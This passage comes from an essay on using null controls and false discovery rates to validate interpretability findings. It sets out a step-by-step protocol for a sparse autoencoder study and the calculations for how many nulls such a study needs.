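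The false discovery formula prevents this mistake because it multiplies the null acceptance rate by the number of candidates. If none of 500 nulls pass, that result is still compatible with an acceptance rate of up to 0.6%, which would mean about 2,400 false hits in a scan of 400,000 candidates.

If the claim concerns only the best unit, researchers should compare it with the best unit from an equally wide null search, because the best result improves as the search widens. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) proves that if an outcome responds roughly linearly to small changes, the best of N random directions improves it by an amount proportional to √(2 log N), regardless of the number of dimensions. This factor is about 3.5 for 500 directions and 5.1 for 400,000.

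Nulls must also go through the filters and the final decision. Qi and Jiang (2026) did this in *Prune to Probe* for a method that decides when a reasoning model can stop. After the model gives an answer, the method briefly suppresses a chosen set of internal units. It checks whether this makes the model more likely to stop than suppressing either of two random sets with the same number of units in each layer. As a baseline, they replaced the chosen units with a third random set and left the rest of the method unchanged. On new mathematics problems, the chosen units saved significantly more computation than the baseline. The baseline didn't repeat the search that found the chosen units, but testing on new problems removed most of the advantage of that search.

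Researchers can't easily repeat their judgement calls for every null, but they can make them on one part of the data and test them on another. Eftekharizadeh used 202 questions to develop the method, 298 to settle the design and 1,616 for a single final test. In the fourth model, erasing the hint's direction had a significant effect of 0.0018 on the 298 questions, but on the final test the effect was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

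### A protocol for a sparse autoencoder study

Suppose a study labels each of 10,000 latents with its most enriched token, then uses ablation to test whether the latent helps predict that token.

1. Write down the claim, the rule for accepting a latent and the results that would count against the pipeline.
2. Divide the text into separate parts for development, labelling and ablation. Fix every filter, prompt and threshold before using the last two parts.
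3. Build nulls for the whole pipeline. One option is to pair a learned latent's activity with text from unrelated documents. This preserves how often and in what bursts it fires, but breaks its link to the tokens. In the ablation step, subtract the latent's direction wherever the transferred activity is above zero.
4. Build a second family for the ablation step by giving active latents the labels of other latents. Match them on firing rate, strength and the frequency of the label.
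5. Set aside a hidden set of nulls, if possible with a different construction. Nobody should use these to adjust the pipeline.
6. Add positive controls with weak as well as strong effects, to find out which effects the test can detect.
7. Give every unit a random code, keep the key away from whoever does the scoring, and run the final pipeline once.
8. Reveal the key. For each family of nulls, report the number tested, the number accepted, the estimated false discovery rate and its interval. Also report the share of positive controls detected and describe the nulls that passed.

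The hidden set serves the same purpose as entrapment peptides in proteomics. If the error rate is much higher on the hidden set than on the nulls used during development, the researchers have probably tuned the pipeline to the development nulls.

The two families of nulls need different calculations. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 latents pass the labelling step and 400 of those pass ablation. If three of 750 nulls pass the whole pipeline, the estimated false discovery rate is 0.4% × 10,000 ÷ 400, or 10%. Latents with borrowed labels skip the labelling step, so their acceptance rate applies only to the 1,000 candidates that reached ablation. If 30 of 750 pass, the estimate is 4% × 1,000 ÷ 400, also 10%. Multiplying by 10,000 instead of 1,000 would wrongly give 100%. This second estimate covers only errors in the ablation step, and it assumes that latents with borrowed labels behave like empty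 latents that passed the labelling step.

### How many nulls?

With 10,000 candidates and 400 findings, each false discovery rate is 25 times the corresponding null acceptance rate. To keep the false discovery rate below 10%, the null acceptance rate must be below 0.4%. If n independent nulls all fail, the upper 95% limit p on the acceptance rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Setting p to 0.004 gives n = log(0.05)/log(0.996), so the study needs about 750 nulls if none pass, about 1,200 if one passes, and about 1,600 if two pass. With 40 findings instead of 400, it needs about 7,500 nulls, and none can pass.

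Qi and Jiang used the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on the risk of stopping a model too early. Their method stopped the model in about 114 multiple-choice cases that it would have answered correctly if allowed to finish. Stopping early made none of those answers wrong, which gives an upper limit of 2.59% on the rate of harm.

Fewer nulls are enough for a weaker guarantee. With 249 nulls and no acceptances, the corrected estimate of the false discovery rate is 1/250 × 25, or 10%, which is enough for a procedure that controls that rate on average over repeated studies. But the upper 95% confidence limit from the same nulls is about 30%.

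A study needs at least 750 nulls, and that number is enough only if none of them passes. If the true false discovery rate is 5%, an empty unit passes 0.2% of the time, so the chance that none of the 750 passes is only 22%. With 5,000 nulls, up to 12 can pass while the upper limit on the false discovery rate stays within 10%, and the study has about a 79% chance of success. These numbers assume that the nulls are independent and meet the equal-chance assumption.

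### Cost and objections

The protocol needs 750 nulls for development and another 750 for the hidden set, which adds 15% to the 10,000 candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several kinds of null, including shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations, require at most one extra run of the network. Nulls made from stored activations take even less computation. Reinitialised blocks take more in an autoencoder study, because researchers may need to train a new autoencoder on the altered network. Human labelling of 750 nulls takes 25 hours at two minutes per unit.

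This is too much for a first look at a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from its recommendations. The exemption is reasonable as long as researchers present their results as candidates, but it no longer applies once they report finding a mechanism. Even early on, 20 nulls can reveal a pipeline that accepts almost anything.

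Better methods don't replace statistics, because researchers need an error rate to tell whether a new method finds more real features or just accepts more units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that many of the proposed improvements, such as limits on a probe's capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. Some researchers would still rather improve the methods than add statistics, and they are right that nulls measure errors without removing them. For example, nulls could not have fixed the localisation score in *PHYSSAE*, which needed replacing.

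A more serious worry is that researchers will choose nulls that are easy to reject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists its own choice of nulls as a limitation. Its first three nulls for the comparison of networks all failed the test, and the researchers judged them too weak and added harder ones. The paper also measures the variety of its nulls by the effective number of types, the exponential of the entropy of the mix. A set with equal numbers of three types scores 3, while one with 90% random directions and 5% each of two other types scores about 1.5. But a varied set can still be easy to reject. The 16 autoencoder nulls scored 2.83 out of 3, and none came close to passing. A better safeguard is to let a critic of the method choose some of the nulls, and to publish how closely they match the candidates.

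If nulls become routine, developers may also tune their methods to reject the usual kinds. They could, for example, write a labelling prompt that picks out the scattered texts that activate random directions. The method would then reject those directions without getting any better at spotting an empty latent. New draws of the same kind of null wouldn't reveal this, so the hidden set would need kinds that the developers had never seen. At least some should be learned latents, because a method can't reject those just for looking artificial.
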